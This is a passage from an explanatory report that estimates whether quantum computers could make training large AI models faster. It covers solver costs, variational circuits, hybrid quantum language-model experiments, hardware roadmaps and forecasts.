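(The 7 is the number of qubits that hold the precision of each number.) One run of the solver therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ T gates. At 10 nanoseconds per gate, the run would take about 370 years.

Finding out which weights are nonzero takes about 460 runs, and estimating their values takes 10¹⁰ runs (100³ / 0.01²). Altogether, the quantum computer needs 1.2 × 10²⁸ T gates, which would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ seconds, or 3.7 trillion years.

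Ordinary training on the same pictures takes:

100 × 10¹² × (3 × 296 × 2,048 + 2) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Processing one picture takes 296 FLOP per weight, much more than the 2 per token for a language model, because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture. The 3 covers the prediction and the gradient, and the final 2 covers the update. A cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 2,500 H100s, would finish in three minutes.

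The classical chips would also produce a trillion trained weights, whereas the quantum computer would return 100. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ in both output and model quality.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expresses the hope that quantum computers will have broad practical uses at 10⁹ to 10¹² operations. A single run of this solver would need a million times the top of that range.

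### A better solver and cheaper readout

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the solver in their estimate is out of date. They chose it because it was the only one with a published estimate for error-corrected hardware. Newer solvers need only on the order of κ × log(1/ε) calls to the matrix, where κ is the condition number and ε is the error, and several papers have worked out the constant factors. *Efficient quantum linear solver algorithm with detailed running costs* (2023) gives an exact formula for the number of calls in one such method. In *A shortcut to an optimal quantum linear system solver*, Dalzell (2024) proved that another needs at most about 61κ calls at an error of 1%.

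The number falls further if the length of the solution vector is already known. In *Constant Factor Analysis of Optimal Quantum Linear Solvers in Practice*, Costa, Dalzell and colleagues (2026) put the worst case at 5.64κ pairs of calls for the same error. In their simulations on random matrices with 32 or 64 rows, the method needed slightly fewer calls.

These counts assume a convenient form of access to the matrix, which takes extra work to provide when rows have many nonzero entries. *An Optimal Quantum Linear Systems Algorithm* (Bravo-Prieto, Harrow and Kothari, 2026) reduces that extra work from a factor of s to √s, where s is the number of nonzero entries per row. The method gives every unknown a separate copy for each equation it appears in. The system then has about N² unknowns instead of N, which would be impractical for a classical computer but only doubles the number of qubits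 a quantum computer needs to store them.

Together, these results give about a million pairs of calls for the trillion-parameter example. If each call takes as many T gates as one of the older simulation steps, which is a guess, a run needs about 6 × 10⁹ T gates and lasts one minute instead of 370 years. This 200-million-fold reduction brings a single run into the range that hardware researchers hope to reach.

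Bravo-Prieto and colleagues also proved that no quantum algorithm can solve every sparse system with fewer than on the order of κ × √s × log(1/ε) calls. Further improvements can therefore only reduce the constant factors, unless the equations have some special structure beyond being sparse.

The best possible readout method could also cut the number of runs from 10¹⁰ to about 10⁶. With both improvements, the quantum computer would take just under two years.

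### Faster chips and slower gates

Other assumptions strongly favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues assume a classical processor that runs at 10⁹ FLOP per second, 400,000 times slower than one H100, and a quantum gate time of 10 nanoseconds. They call the first figure relatively pessimistic and the second optimistic. Ten nanoseconds is about a hundredth of a single error-correction cycle on Willow. The usual assumption for future superconducting machines is 10 microseconds per protected operation, a thousand times longer.

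The next table shows how these changes affect the result. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. The times are for 100 training steps at 10¹² parameters with 100 nonzero weights. All the figures are recalculated from the formulas.

| Assumptions | Quantum time at 10¹² parameters | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| As in Wolf and colleagues | 3.7 trillion years | About 10²¹ |
| Classical cluster at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 3.7 trillion years | About 10³⁰ |
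| Better solver | 18,000 years | About 5 × 10²¹ |
| Best possible readout | 1.8 years | About 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| T gates at 10 microseconds | 1,800 years | About 5 × 10²⁰ |

The classical cluster still takes three minutes. After all four changes, the crossover is within a factor of about two of its starting point, but the time needed to reach it has fallen from trillions of years to about 2,800 years. A language model with batches of 10 million tokens requires about 33 times as much arithmetic per weight in each step as the image network. If the method worked on such a model at all, the last crossover would fall to about 10¹⁹ parameters, still ten million times the size of a trillion-parameter model.

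Wolf and colleagues say that parallel processing could drastically reduce their crossover times, but this is true only if the quantum side also gets faster. Speeding up only the classical side pushes the crossover to larger models, as the second row shows.

The readout runs are independent, so they could be spread across many quantum computers. With the better solver, the best possible readout and 10-nanosecond gates, a million quantum computers could do one run each and finish in about a minute. That would be faster than the 2,500 H100s, though 10,000 H100s would need only 45 seconds. With 10-microsecond gates, the million quantum computers would take 16 hours. Splitting a single run across several machines would help more, but nobody has shown that this works for linear solvers.

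Smaller omissions also make the estimate too favourable to the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues do not count the work of preparing helper states for T gates, or the readout runs that fail to return the final weights. If all 101 points in time had equal weight in the quantum state, the machine would have to discard at least 99 runs in 100. Adding idle steps at the end would make a useful result more likely but also raise the condition number.

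They also allow just one T gate for looking up a matrix entry. With 100 nonzero weights and about 10,000 terms in each update rule, the machine must look up entries in a table of roughly a million coefficients. A simple circuit that works through every position would need 4 million T gates per look-up. A circuit that fetches entries in pages could do it with about 30,000, if the machine had some 4,000 spare logical qubits. Even with that circuit, each run of the improved solver would take about ten times longer.

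### Other algorithms

Wolf and colleagues' result applies to one method, so it does not show that quantum training is impossible or always slower. A method that generated its coefficients from a compact rule would avoid the gradient calculation, and one that needed only a few numbers as output would avoid most of the readout. The result also does not rule out a different algorithm with a smaller speedup and less overhead.

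The speed of the hardware sets the minimum speedup such an algorithm would need. At 100,000 protected operations a second and a thousand T gates per multiplication, a quantum computer does about 100 multiplications a second. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the first worked example takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s complete in 17 days. A cubic speedup over the whole run would reduce those operations to about 1.8 × 10⁸ steps, which the quantum computer would finish in 21 days if each step took about as long as a multiplication.

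If the algorithm had to handle each gradient step separately, it would have 1.5 seconds, enough for about 150 multiplications, to do the work of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That would take a speedup of between the eighth and ninth power. Hoefler and colleagues note that Scott Aaronson and others have proved that quantum speedups for unstructured problems cannot exceed the fourth power, so such an algorithm would have to exploit some structure in neural network training that nobody has yet found. It is therefore sensible to combine many training steps into one problem, as Liu and colleagues do, even though their own method falls short.

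## Can small quantum processors help to train a large model in other ways?

In two experiments in 2026, researchers at Multiverse Computing and their partners put small quantum circuits into large language models and ran the circuits on an IBM quantum processor. Classical chips did all the training, and neither team reported faster training. Small quantum processors might still help indirectly, by producing data for AI models to learn from.

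### Circuits with adjustable gates

The training algorithms in the earlier sections need large fault-tolerant machines. Research on quantum machine learning with smaller machines mostly uses variational circuits, also called quantum neural networks. Some of the gates in a variational circuit rotate qubits by adjustable angles, which act as the circuit's equivalent of a neural network's weights. The quantum processor runs the circuit many times to get an average output. A classical computer then calculates the loss, chooses new angles and sends them back for the next round.

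*Almost fault-tolerant quantum machine learning with drastic overhead reduction* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to recognise handwritten digits. The circuit encodes a picture's pixel values as the amplitudes of a quantum state. Each layer rotates every qubit by trainable amounts and then entangles the qubits with fixed gates. Each possible digit has its own qubit, and the answer is the digit whose qubit has the highest average measurement. Only the predictions need a quantum processor, and in this study GPUs simulated them, which took three to six days for each type of noise tested.

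### What a gradient costs

Take a single qubit in state 0 and rotate it by an angle θ. If a measured 0 counts as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, the average over many runs is cos θ. To find how this average changes with θ, the parameter-shift rule uses two other angles:

slope = ½ × (average at θ + 90° − average at θ − 90°)

At θ = 30°, the two averages are −0.5 and 0.5, so the slope is −0.5, which is exactly −sin 30°.

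Kerenidis notes that the parameter-shift rule needs two circuit evaluations for every parameter at each gradient step. Backpropagation computes a classical network's whole gradient with about three times the work of calculating the loss, but it relies on saved intermediate results, and a quantum computer cannot copy its intermediate states to save them.

With a million parameters, the rule needs two million different circuits for a single training example. Both Multiverse experiments ran each circuit 8,192 times, which gives averages accurate to about 0.01. Doing the same for two million circuits would take 16 billion runs. In one of those experiments, 8,192 runs of a circuit took about 12 seconds, including overhead. At that rate, one gradient for one example would take nine months. A classical network with a million weights needs about 6 million FLOP per token, which an H100 performs in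 15 billionths of a second. This comparison favors the quantum processor, because the IBM circuits were only about 20 steps deep and a circuit with a million adjustable gates would be much deeper.

Some methods use fewer circuits. Random sampling can estimate a gradient from a handful of circuits regardless of the number of parameters, but the estimate is noisier. Kerenidis's own method reduces the number of circuits by a factor of n/k, where n is the number of qubits and k is the number of particles the circuit simulates. With 700 qubits and 100 particles, it reduces the number sevenfold. Jordan's gradient algorithm needs only one evaluation, but it requires far more logical qubits than a small processor has.

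### Barren plateaus

As a typical variational circuit gains qubits, its gradients shrink exponentially and its loss becomes nearly flat almost everywhere. Researchers call this a barren plateau.

A simple circuit shows how it happens. Rotate each of n qubits by its own random angle, measure them all and multiply the results together, again counting 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. The average is:

cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

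The square of each cosine averages ½, so the typical size of the product is 2^(−n/2), and its slopes are just as small. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Telling such a slope apart from zero takes around 10¹⁵ runs, which would take 36 years at a million runs a second.

Hardware errors also cause barren plateaus. Ordinary plateaus usually leave some steep regions near the minima, but Kang and colleagues explain that noise in a deep circuit flattens the loss everywhere. Full error correction would prevent this, but they estimate that a circuit with ten logical qubits and 100 layers would need about 1.8 million physical qubits, nearly all of them for distilling the helper states for T gates. Correcting only the two-qubit gates would reduce the total to about 35,000. In their simulations, the digit classifier could still learn when its uncorrected rotation gates had an error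 rate of about 0.13%.

### Can a classical computer do the same job?

Several kinds of variational circuit provably avoid barren plateaus. But *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) argues that the structure that keeps these circuits' gradients large often makes the circuits easy to simulate on a classical computer.

In the simple circuit above, measuring only the first qubit gives an average of cos θ₁. The slope of this average stays large however many qubits there are, but only because the other qubits don't affect the result, so a classical computer can ignore them. (This circuit has no entanglement, so it is easy to simulate anyway.) The same thing happens in shallow circuits whose gates connect only neighbouring qubits. After L layers, a measurement of one qubit depends on at most 2L qubits. For a circuit with 1,000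 qubits and 10 layers, a classical computer has to simulate at most 20 qubits. This takes about a million amplitudes, which a laptop can handle easily.

More generally, the loss of a variational circuit measures the overlap between a quantum state and the quantity being measured. Both belong to a space that grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and objects in such a large space usually overlap very little. Circuits that avoid barren plateaus confine the relevant part of the calculation to a much smaller space, where a classical computer can carry it out. Cerezo and colleagues found such a space in all 11 families of circuits they examined. The classical method works for every setting of the gates in six of these families and for most settings in the other five. Sometimes a quantum computer has to measure the input state, but only once, before training starts.

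They argue from a survey of cases and do not claim a general proof. They constructed a circuit that has large gradients and is hard to simulate under standard cryptographic assumptions, although they describe it as highly contrived. They also note that a classical simulation can be efficient in theory but too slow to use, in which case a smaller quantum advantage could still be possible.

Another objection concerns the five families that are easy to simulate at most settings but not all. *Dynamic parameterized quantum circuits* (2024) raises the possibility that training could lead such a circuit to settings that are hard to simulate. This doesn't seem to happen with quantum convolutional networks, a leading design based on classical image-recognition networks. *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable* (2024) found that, in standard tests, a classical computer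 could simulate these networks at random settings and also reproduce their training. Monbroussou and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual test datasets, which can be classified from simple measurements that classical computers handle easily.

The general question is still open, according to *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026). *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) explains that avoiding a barren plateau does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate, but classical computers can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples. The known plateau-free circuits that are hard to simulate are artificial, such as ones that imitate Shor's algorithm, and *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) says they have no practical use for machine learning.

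Kerenidis's design is meant to be a more useful exception. Its gradients shrink only as a power of the number of qubits, while the best known classical simulation takes about 10¹⁵ operations per query when k is 100. But the gradients are still small. Their variance is proportional to k³/n⁵, or about 10⁻⁷ for 400 qubits if constant factors are ignored, so measuring a typical gradient takes around ten million runs. Each gradient step at that size needs 160,000 circuits, so even at a million runs a second, one step on one data point would take 19 days. Kerenidis also leaves open whether the functions such a circuit can learn are useful for real tasks.

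### Tests against classical models

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. Standard classical models did better overall. The quantum models were often just as accurate, or more accurate, without their entangling gates, which suggests that quantum effects contributed little to their performance.

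Later results have been similar. Monbroussou and colleagues cite a time series benchmark in which variational circuits did no better than classical models of comparable complexity. They think quantum circuits are most likely to help with data that is periodic, scarce or produced by a quantum system, but language models learn from text, which is none of these.

### A quantum module in a 30-billion-parameter model

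The larger of the two Multiverse experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly released language model with 30 billion parameters arranged in 48 blocks. Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, replaced eight consecutive blocks, about 16% of the model's parameters, with a single module of 145,281 parameters. The module splits the 2,048 numbers that represent a token into 32 groups and feeds each group into its own eight-qubit circuit. A classical layer then turns the measurements back into numbers for the rest of the model. This layer holds 90% of the module's parameters, and the circuits' adjustable gates account for fewer than 2,000.

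The team measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the unmodified model scored 8.67 and the version with the module scored 8.75. That is a small loss for removing so much of the model, but the eight blocks came from the middle of the network, where individual blocks matter little. Deleting one of them without replacing it raised perplexity only to 8.79. The module also had 20,000 steps of training that the original model did not get.

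Replacing a more important block, the second in the network, was a harder test:

| What takes the block's place | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The original block | 8.67 |
| A classical network with about as many parameters as the module | 9.01 |
| The quantum module | 9.31 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| The module without its circuits and the layer that reads them | 12.79 |

The circuits and the layer that reads them clearly help, but a classical network of the same size helps slightly more. Amoussou and colleagues also switched off the entangling gates, which improved perplexity from 9.23 to 8.99 in otherwise identical training runs. Leaving all the gates at random, untrained angles gave 9.08. Most of these checks used only one training run each, so the ranking could change with more runs. The results still suggest that the module needs neither entanglement nor trained gates, and that the classical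 layer can learn what is needed by itself.

All the perplexity figures come from classical simulation. The team ran the trained circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor for only a few short answers, including one that correctly named the capital of Spain. Each token took three submissions, each lasting about a minute and a half. Measuring perplexity on the same Wikipedia text would have taken on the order of a million submissions, or about three years. Adding a rough version of the processor's errors to the simulation made the eight-block version 6.4% worse, leaving it just 1.4% better than deleting the blocks. The actual advantage may be smaller, because the errors measured on the processor were about twice as large as the simulation assumed.

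The module saved no training time. The team added it to a model that was already trained, then trained the module itself by simulating its circuits on classical hardware. They claimed no quantum advantage and aimed only to show that such a hybrid model can be built and run.

### Two-qubit adapters in Llama

An adapter is a small trainable part added to a finished model whose own weights stay fixed. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) added a 6,144-parameter adapter to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The adapter divides the 4,096 numbers that represent a token into 1,024 groups of four. Each group becomes the four amplitudes of a two-qubit state, which a trained gate then rotates. Measuring the state many times gives the sizes of the new amplitudes but not their signs, so the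 method copies the signs from the input.

In classical calculations, the adapter improved perplexity by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752. A classical matrix in the same place did better, at 8.585, but it had about 2,700 times as many parameters. Some of the adapter's gain may come from extra training on Wikipedia text, which made up 22% of its training text and was also the source of the test text.

Aizpurua and colleagues highlight two multiple-choice questions that the model with the adapter answered correctly and the original got wrong. The questions come from an exam covering dozens of subjects, on which the two models' overall scores differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Adding adapters throughout the network improved perplexity by 5.45% but made the model worse at some reasoning tests.

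The Live Science headline *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* is misleading, because the adapter was trained entirely on classical computers. The IBM processor only ran the finished adapter, at about three minutes per token, and one full exchange took 4 hours and 24 minutes. Running the adapter on a classical chip takes about 16,000 multiplications, which an H100 can do in less than a billionth of a second. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers can easily simulate these two-qubit circuits.

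The researchers hope that larger circuits will eventually represent transformations that would take far too many parameters to store classically. Current hardware is a long way from that. In a simulation of the processor's errors with a smaller language model, moving from two-qubit to three-qubit circuits made perplexity 35 times worse, and the model stopped producing coherent text. Larger circuits would also be harder to train, since this experiment avoided computing gradients on a quantum processor only by using circuits small enough to train classically.

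### Training data from quantum computers

Quantum computers are well suited to simulating molecules and materials, which also follow quantum mechanics. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) describes a quantum computer as a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory that could produce training data for AI. Both authors have a stake in the idea, since Maria Spiropulu, a Caltech physicist, co-founded a quantum networking company and Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory.

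Their main example is chemistry. Some AI models learn to predict the forces between atoms from calculations of how electrons behave in molecules. Classical methods are less accurate when the electrons interact strongly, and the AI model inherits the errors. A quantum computer could supply more accurate calculations for the model to learn from. It could also help to work out the shapes of proteins attached to other molecules or to cell membranes, where laboratory measurements often fail. A third use would be to simulate the hot, dense plasma that exists for only trillionths to billionths of a second in a fusion experiment.

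The results so far are more limited. Spiropulu and Neven report that Google's Willow processor was faster than classical supercomputers at calculating how information spreads through a quantum system. Google and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then used a related method to find geometric details of small organic molecules. Extending that method to proteins is still a proposal, and the plasma simulations would need a far larger quantum computer than any that exists.

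Data from such a machine would not speed up each training step. Classical chips would still have to process every new example, so adding examples to an otherwise unchanged training set would increase the total FLOP. Better data could reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of skill in chemistry, but that would be a gain in a narrow field.

The amount of data would also be small. Finding one energy level of FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing molecule, takes more than 250 million protected operations, or at least 42 minutes at 100,000 operations a second. A million such results would take one quantum computer about 80 years. At ten tokens each, they would total 10 million tokens, a millionth of the 10 trillion in the worked example. That could be valuable to a specialised chemistry model, which can learn from relatively few accurate examples, but it would have very little effect on the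 training of a general language model.

Spiropulu and Neven also suggest that quantum links could ease communication between distant data centres that train a model together. For some problems, sending quantum states instead of ordinary bits takes exponentially less communication. These savings apply when the receiver needs only a short answer. But data centres that share a training run normally exchange long lists of gradients or weights. By Holevo's theorem, sending such a list as qubits would take about as many qubits as the list has bits.

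## How soon could quantum training become practical?

Quantum training is unlikely to become practical before the early 2030s, and it may never be. Four conditions must all be met. Someone must build a fault-tolerant quantum computer that is big and fast enough. Someone must find an algorithm with much more than a quadratic speedup for work that matters in training. The machine must take in data and return trained weights without losing the time it saved. The whole system must also cost less than buying more classical chips. At about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings, the 10,000 chips in the first worked example cost about $500 million. A quantum computer that arrives in 2033 will have to compete with the classical chips available by then.

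### Reasoning about four conditions at once

The four conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would not give the correct chance that all of them are met. A better algorithm, for example, might run on a smaller machine, which would make the hardware and cost conditions easier to meet. If each condition had a 50% chance, multiplying would give about 6%, but the answer would be 50% if the conditions always held or failed together. The starting probabilities would also be guesses.

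Whatever probability each condition has, the four together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, and quantum training can't arrive until all four hold. Quantum computers have roadmaps, measured error rates and a history of targets met and missed, so people can make reasonable estimates of when a given machine will arrive. There is no such record for a missing algorithm, which someone could publish next month or which might not exist. Hardware dates therefore give only the earliest possible date for quantum training.

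### What the developers plan to build

IBM has the most specific targets. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* reports that Starling, IBM's first planned fault-tolerant computer, would be able to run 100 million operations. IBM's 2025 roadmap follows it with Blue Jay in 2033, which would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion operations.

Quantinuum expects its fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029, and has spoken of it having hundreds of logical qubits. The company says the accuracy of Helios is already within Apollo's target range. If every logical operation failed as rarely as the stored qubit on Helios, about five times in a million, a computation would have a 50% chance of completing 140,000 operations without an error. Completing Starling's 100 million operations with the same chance of success would require an error rate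 about 700 times lower.

IonQ, another trapped-ion company, has the most ambitious plan. In 2025 it announced a target of at least 40,000 logical qubits in 2030. Google's roadmap ends with a million physical qubits but gives no date for them, although the company said in 2021 that it hoped to have a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. Infleqtion, a neutral-atom company, has a contract to install a fault-tolerant machine in Illinois in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). It recently entangled 30 logical qubits made from 80 physical ones. Using so few physical qubits per logical qubit usually means that the code detects errors but doesn't correct them.

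The US Department of Energy has set a nearer target of 100 logical qubits running 100,000 hard operations, such as T gates, by late 2028. IBM (2026) puts its own record at 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations, a 230-fold gap in operations. The real gap is wider, because IBM discarded nearly all the runs in its experiments on logical circuits and used T gates that needed no distillation.

### Have they kept earlier promises?

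Companies have often met their short-term targets and revised the longer ones. IBM promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021 to 2023 and delivered all three. In its 2022 roadmap, it promised a 4,158-qubit system called Kookaburra for 2025. IBM now uses that name for a different design, planned for 2026, which combines protected memory with a unit that computes on it. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* gives November as the expected month for IBM to present it.

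At that month's conference, IBM (2026) announced a 520-qubit version of its Nighthawk processor, designed to run 10,000 operations without full error correction. The company plans to link two of these processors in 2027. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes an Ars Technica report that IBM had earlier planned to link nine smaller processors. The total number of qubits stays the same.

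IBM also aimed to demonstrate quantum advantage by the end of 2026. *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) calls that goal "generally accepted as met". That assessment is generous, because classical simulations quickly caught up with the July circuit. IBM's next goal is to show an impact on industry by 2028.

Quantinuum promised its Helios quantum computer for 2025 and delivered it that November. But no company has yet delivered a large fault-tolerant computer, so none has a track record on the promise that matters most for quantum training.

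### DARPA's independent check

DARPA, the US defence research agency, is testing these plans in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The agency wants to know whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. Companies first describe their machine, then spend a year on a detailed development plan, and finally let a government team test their hardware.

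In October 2026 Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in the final stage of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. Quantinuum and the neutral-atom company QuEra were not among them, although both were among the 11 second-stage companies listed in *DARPA Advances 11 Companies to Next Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Phase* (Smith, 2025). DARPA expects more companies to advance, so their absence doesn't mean they have failed.

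The programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, has become more confident this year. In March he said it seemed likely that someone would succeed by 2033, as Collins (2026) reported in *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*. In October he said that DARPA "increasingly" expected it. His view deserves some weight because companies share technical details with his team, including prototype data from IonQ. But the hardware tests have only begun, and IonQ's will run through 2029. A machine could also pay for itself in chemistry but be useless for training AI.

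### Planned operations and what training needs

The next table compares the planned machines with the trillion-parameter example from the crossover estimates, in which the quantum computer runs 100 training steps and returns 100 nonzero weights.

| Machine or task | Logical qubits | Operations in one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy target, 2028 | 100 | 10⁵ | – |
| IBM Starling, 2029 | About 200 | 10⁸ | – |
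| IBM Blue Jay, 2033 | 2,000 | 10⁹ | – |
| Training example, better solver and best possible readout | At least 130 | 6 × 10⁹ | About 10⁶ |
| Training example, as in Wolf and colleagues | At least 130 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 10¹⁰ |

The training rows count only T gates, while IBM's totals may include easier operations, which would make its machines look more capable than they are. By this comparison, one run with the better solver is only about six times Blue Jay's limit, so a computer built in the mid-2030s might be able to complete it.

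But it would have to do so a million times, which is why the crossover estimates came to about 1,800 years with realistic gate speeds. More reliable qubits would not shorten that time much. Shortening it substantially would take much faster gates, a very large number of quantum computers or a different algorithm. Wolf and colleagues suggest redesigning the classical part of training to work with partial solutions, which might avoid the readout altogether, but they offer this only as a direction for research.

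### How the requirements for factoring fell

Estimates of the hardware a quantum computation needs can fall a long way before anyone builds the machine. The best precedent is the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that this estimate fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025.

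In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits would be needed. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists their machine at about 6,190 logical qubits. Gidney reduced the physical-qubit estimate to under a million in 2025, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) brought it below 100,000. The latest estimate is in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits.

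| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | – |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Smaller algorithm, denser storage of idle qubits |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Codes that link distant qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Similar codes, on a different kind of qubit |

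The number of physical qubits per logical qubit measures progress in error correction separately from progress in algorithms. Between 2019 and 2025, better algorithms cut the number of logical qubits from 6,190 to about 1,400, a factor of 4.4. Better error correction cut the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from about 3,200 to about 700, a similar factor. The number of logical qubits has hardly fallen since. Pappalardo and colleagues use 1,433 logical qubits but only 16 physical qubits for each, so nearly all of the latest 40-fold reduction in physical qubits comes from error-correcting codes and assumptions about hardware.

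Some of those assumptions are bold. A cat qubit stores its state in a microwave field, and flips between 0 and 1 become exponentially rarer as the field gets stronger. Sign errors increase only in proportion to the field's strength, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct those. Pappalardo and colleagues assume no flips during the computation, which in practice means about one per qubit in 100 years. They acknowledge this is far beyond anything measured so far. If flips happened about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 cat qubits.

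*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper led by Google researchers, objects to *The Pinnacle Architecture* on similar grounds. Each qubit would need links to ten others, some of them far away, and nobody has an efficient way to decode the error checks. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) mentions an even lower estimate from Caltech that Shor's algorithm would need as few as 10,000 neutral atoms.

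The reductions since 2019 have been in qubits rather than operations. The 2019 method took about 2.6 billion Toffoli gates. The version used by Pappalardo and colleagues takes about 760 million per run but needs nearly ten runs, for a total of 7.3 billion. The number of operations is the main obstacle to quantum training, so a similar fall in qubits would do little to make it practical.

Operation counts can also fall. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* describes submitted circuits for point addition, the main step in attacking elliptic-curve encryption. Lower scores are better, and by late July 2026 the best circuit scored more than 50% below a reference circuit, although the two used different counting conventions. Halving the count is useful, but the training example needs a reduction of many orders of magnitude.

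### Why training has no equivalent of Shor's algorithm

Researchers working on factoring started with an algorithm they knew would work. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 77, for example, one can take the powers of 18 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 77. The remainders repeat every 30 steps. The power at half that number of steps, 18¹⁵, leaves a remainder of 43. Of the numbers on either side of 43, 42 shares the factor 7 with 77 and 44 shares the factor 11, so 77 = 7 × 11. The quantum computer is needed only to find the 30, which it does by interference.

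Factoring has a short input and a short answer, which anyone can check by multiplying. The best known classical attack on RSA-2048 takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, operations, so a quantum computer would still be faster even with very slow gates. Researchers could therefore spend three decades reducing the overhead without worrying that the speedup would disappear.

Nothing of comparable standing exists for training. Liu and colleagues proved a speedup, but it depends on conditions that ordinary networks don't meet, and their method competes with backpropagation, which is already efficient.

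Spiropulu and Neven are more optimistic. They count at least 70 known quantum algorithms with an advantage that grows with problem size, consider many of them useful for AI, and expect more. One recent example, decoded quantum interferometry, finds good approximate answers to certain optimization problems in far fewer steps than known classical methods. They also mention an XPRIZE contest for useful quantum algorithms that drew 320 entries. But optimization methods like decoded quantum interferometry help most where good solutions are hard to find. Gradient descent already finds good weights for language models, and training is expensive because of the amount of arithmetic it takes.

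### What forecasters expect

Most surveys and forecasting questions about useful quantum computers concern cryptography. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, regularly asks specialists when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In its 2024 survey, 32 experts gave an average chance of between 19% and 34% within ten years, depending on how one reads the ranges they chose. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave about a 20% chance of quantum computers breaking today's cryptography before the end of 2030, with a median date of 2040. Both forecasts came before the 2026 estimates and the latest results on Helios, so they may underestimate how soon this could happen.

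According to The Vanguard USA, the US Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that most industry experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s.

None of these forecasts is about training AI. A computer that broke RSA-2048 in 2035 would show that large fault-tolerant machines work, but it would leave the algorithm, the readout and the cost unresolved. Quantum training should therefore be less likely than code-breaking by any given date, unless someone finds a training algorithm that needs a smaller machine than code-breaking does. The hardware alone is a good reason to think quantum training very unlikely before 2030. By the mid-2030s, the hardware may no longer be an obstacle, and the forecast would then depend almost entirely on whether anyone has found an algorithm.

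### Could AI find the missing algorithm?

AI systems already help with quantum research, mostly by improving human designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, published in 2024, treats the removal of T gates from a circuit as a game. It beat earlier automatic methods on a set of arithmetic circuits and rediscovered a fast way to multiply in certain number systems. Asianet Newsable reported that Infleqtion says an AI-assisted discovery halved the number of physical gates in one important logical operation. Pappalardo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to review their text and code, rewrite some sections and draw some of the figures.

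AI has also contributed to theory. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof he wrote with Freek Witteveen. The proof was about the limits of a technique for reducing errors in quantum proof-checking and did not give a new algorithm.

These cases make further savings in gates and qubits quite likely. They are weak evidence that AI will find a fast training algorithm, because none of them produced a large new speedup. Some obstacles, such as Holevo's limit on readout, are theorems, which no AI system can get around. An AI system might still find hidden structure in neural network training that those theorems don't cover. But the same system could also look for better classical training methods, which developers could use immediately on chips they already own.

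### Signs that should change the forecast

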